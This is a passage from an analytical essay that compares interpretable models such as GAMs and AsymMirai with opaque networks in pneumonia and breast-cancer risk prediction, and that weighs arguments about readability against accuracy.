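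Testing the models on held-back patients could not have revealed the fault, because those patients had received the same care as the ones in the training data. Suppose 10 percent of all pneumonia patients die, while asthmatic patients die at a rate of 5 percent with intensive care and 25 percent at home. The test data would include only asthmatic patients who had received intensive care, so a model that ranked asthmatic patients as low-risk would score better than one that ranked them as high-risk. If a hospital used the higher-scoring model to send 1,000 asthmatic patients home, 250 would die, compared with 50 under intensive care.

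The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but the hospital needed to know who would die without it. In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says such a model is correct for an insurer but needs repair before doctors use it. More data of the same kind would not help. In earlier slides, *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) notes that collecting the right data would be unethical, since doctors would have to withhold treatment from asthmatic patients.

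Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues returned to its other pneumonia data set, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features. They also used the records of nearly 300,000 patients to predict which ones would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC on patients held back from training.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
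| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosting) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GAM with pairs was the most accurate model on the pneumonia data and nearly as accurate as the best model on the other task. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would make them about as accurate as the GAM.

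The asthma effect appeared again in one of the GAM's 56 plots. Other plots showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate plot showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had entered normal rates as zero. A doctor can remove a misleading term from the model or redraw it. To redraw the asthma term so that asthma raises the risk, the doctor has to judge by how much.

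Caruana and colleagues write that the 1990s networks had "certainly" learned the asthma rule, while Caruana's 2017 slides say "probably". An AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, also describes it as a belief that the networks had learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. One can test for the asthma rule by changing "asthma" from no to yes in each patient's record, running the network again and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. With 46 features, this would take a morning, and it would probably have exposed the asthma problem. But such tests reveal an effect, including one that appears only in combination with other features, only if someone thinks to look for it, whereas the GAM's 56 plots show everything the model can do.

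This advantage shrinks as the model grows. The GAM for hospital readmission has 4,456 terms, and looking at every plot for one minute would take about 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. That helps explain a single prediction, but it is a poor way to find a fault like the asthma rule, because the list would leave out a term that wrongly lowers a patient's risk.

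### Breast cancer risk

Mirai, a deep network, predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer over the next one to five years. Its developers trained it on images from 56,786 patients. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), a team that included Rudin, found that Mirai relied heavily on differences between the two breasts. When they replaced the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other, Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even if the image contained a suspicious lesion. They then built a simpler counterpart called *AsymMirai*.

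AsymMirai keeps the convolutional network that forms the first part of Mirai and turns each image into a grid of features. It then subtracts the left breast's features from the right's and finds the area where they differ most. It does this for two viewing angles and averages the two differences to get a risk score. A radiologist can see both areas as boxes on the mammogram. Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on the same screening images, from 16,314 patients in the one-year test and fewer in the tests over longer periods.

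| Cancer within | Mirai (AUC) | AsymMirai (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Mirai is almost certainly more accurate than AsymMirai. Given one woman who will develop cancer within five years and one who won't, Mirai ranks them correctly 71 times in 100 and AsymMirai 66 times. Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap. But both models scored the same women, so direct tests of the differences are more informative, and these gave P = 0.002 for one-year predictions and P < 0.001 for the other periods.

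Suppose a screening programme offers extra scans to women with high scores, and each model wrongly flags 10 percent of the women who will stay healthy. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, Mirai would flag about 31 of every 100 women who will develop cancer within five years, and AsymMirai about 24. Among 2,000 such women, Mirai would flag about 130 more than AsymMirai. This is a rough estimate, but the difference seems too large to call negligible.

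The readable model had some benefits. In one false alarm, the box showed that AsymMirai had based its score on a breast implant visible in only one of the two images, and in another, the patient's breast was badly positioned. A radiologist could discount such scores, whereas Mirai gives only a number. The study did not test whether radiologists who saw the boxes made better decisions. Donnelly and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.92 for three-year risk among 183 patients whose boxes stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. That figure is based on very few cancers, because only five patients in the larger group with stable boxes developed the disease.

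AsymMirai is also only partly readable. It shows where the breasts differ, but an opaque network still determines what counts as a difference. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with Mirai's, so asymmetry accounts for roughly half the variation in Mirai's scores. Two papers from 2025 build on the idea. *VMRA-MaR* adds a measure of asymmetry to a larger network that tracks changes across screenings, and *Mammo-FM* combines AsymMirai's design with a newer image encoder and trains it partly to imitate Mirai.

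Older formulas based on age, family history and similar facts are easier to understand than AsymMirai but often much less accurate than networks. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* reports a five-year AUC of 0.81 for a new network, against 0.57 for the Tyrer-Cuzick formula and 0.52 for the Gail formula. Much of the gap may come from the extra information in the mammogram, which only the network used.

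More recently, interpretable models have also been less accurate than opaque ones on ordinary tabular data. In Koike's 2026 comparison, a GAM with pairwise interactions had about a fifth more error in predicting hourly bike rentals than the best opaque model, although both used the same information. A company that relied on the GAM to decide how many bikes to put out would be off by about nine more bikes in a typical hour than if it used the opaque model.

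### Readability or proven accuracy

Rudin would object to judging these cases by scores on a fixed data set. She argues that an interpretable model helps people find errors in the data, correct false assumptions and design better features, so the next version is more accurate. She saw this in her work on New York's power grid.

The pneumonia case supports part of this argument, since the plots exposed faults in the data that no test score would have revealed. But what people learn from a readable model can also improve an opaque one, as *VMRA-MaR* illustrates. A hospital could use a GAM to find faults in its records, correct them, and train a network on the corrected data. Whether the GAM would still be as accurate as the network would depend on the problem.

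The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should put accuracy first. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his case before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain how lithium stabilises mood. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain it. Because a less accurate model puts patients at risk, he calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a benefit that makes up for the risk.

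Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems can be useful in medicine, but they reject a general rule that accuracy comes first. They argue that a more accurate diagnosis helps patients only if doctors act on it properly. Some doctors want a system only to point out suspicious areas, and knowing why it highlighted an area may then matter more than a small gain in accuracy. Research also suggests that experts are more likely to reject an algorithm's good advice when the algorithm seems opaque, and designers have to take this into account even if it is irrational.

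This could matter in the screening example. Suppose that doctors order the extra scan for 95 percent of the women AsymMirai flags but only 70 percent of those Mirai flags. Out of every 100 women who will develop cancer, about 23 would get the scan with AsymMirai and 22 with Mirai. These percentages are invented, and whether AsymMirai would come out ahead depends on the real ones. In the apartment experiments, people followed a readable model no more closely than a hidden one, and seeing the weights sometimes made them worse at noticing its mistakes. Those participants were not doctors, but the results are a reason not to assume that readability will make up for lost accuracy.

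London's comparison with drugs also has a weakness. Doctors can trust a drug they don't understand because trials have shown that patients who take it do better. A high AUC on old records is much weaker evidence. The pneumonia networks were the most accurate models, yet they could have killed people. Accuracy can also fall when a model moves to a new hospital. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports that Mirai had a C-index, a measure similar to the AUC, of only 0.63 among Mexican women, and of 0.55 on one make of mammography machine, though with a wide margin of error. London's argument is strong when a trial has shown that an opaque model improves patients' health, but a hospital that has only a test score still needs a way to look for faults, and using a readable model is one of the better ways.

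### How far the cases generalise

Most of these cases come from advocates of readable models. Rudin took part in the credit contest and in the research on rule lists and *AsymMirai*, and Caruana and colleagues had helped develop the GAMs they tested on pneumonia. Their results may well be right, but a failed attempt to build a readable model is less likely to become a famous example. The problems also tend to suit readable models. FICO's contest supplied 23 meaningful features, and predictions of reoffending are so noisy that many models will do about equally well, as the work on Rashomon sets suggests.

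A comparison can mislead when either model is weak. The aftershock network looked impressive against the traditional stress criterion but not against a logistic regression. An early network for breast cancer risk gave a similar result. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* reports an AUC of 0.68 for the network, 0.62 for Tyrer-Cuzick and 0.67 for a logistic regression on standard clinical risk factors. Combining those factors with the network raised the AUC to 0.70. A comparison with Tyrer-Cuzick alone would suggest that using a simple model lowers the AUC by 0.06, when the logistic regression was only 0.01 below the network.

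A simple model can also depend on expert work that isn't visible in the model itself. The three cloud features came from people who understood both the satellite and the ice, and the credit team used its knowledge of lending to sort the features into groups. Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take significant effort and that many organisations lack people trained to build them, but she thinks the effort is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences. Expert choices don't always improve accuracy, though. In the pneumonia project, doctors had divided age and other measurements into ranges that made clinical sense. When Caruana and colleagues trained their GAM on these ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

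One of Rudin's policy proposals would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The resulting comparisons would depend less on which cases researchers choose to publish. A company would still have little reason to try hard with the interpretable model, so outsiders would need to be able to repeat its work.
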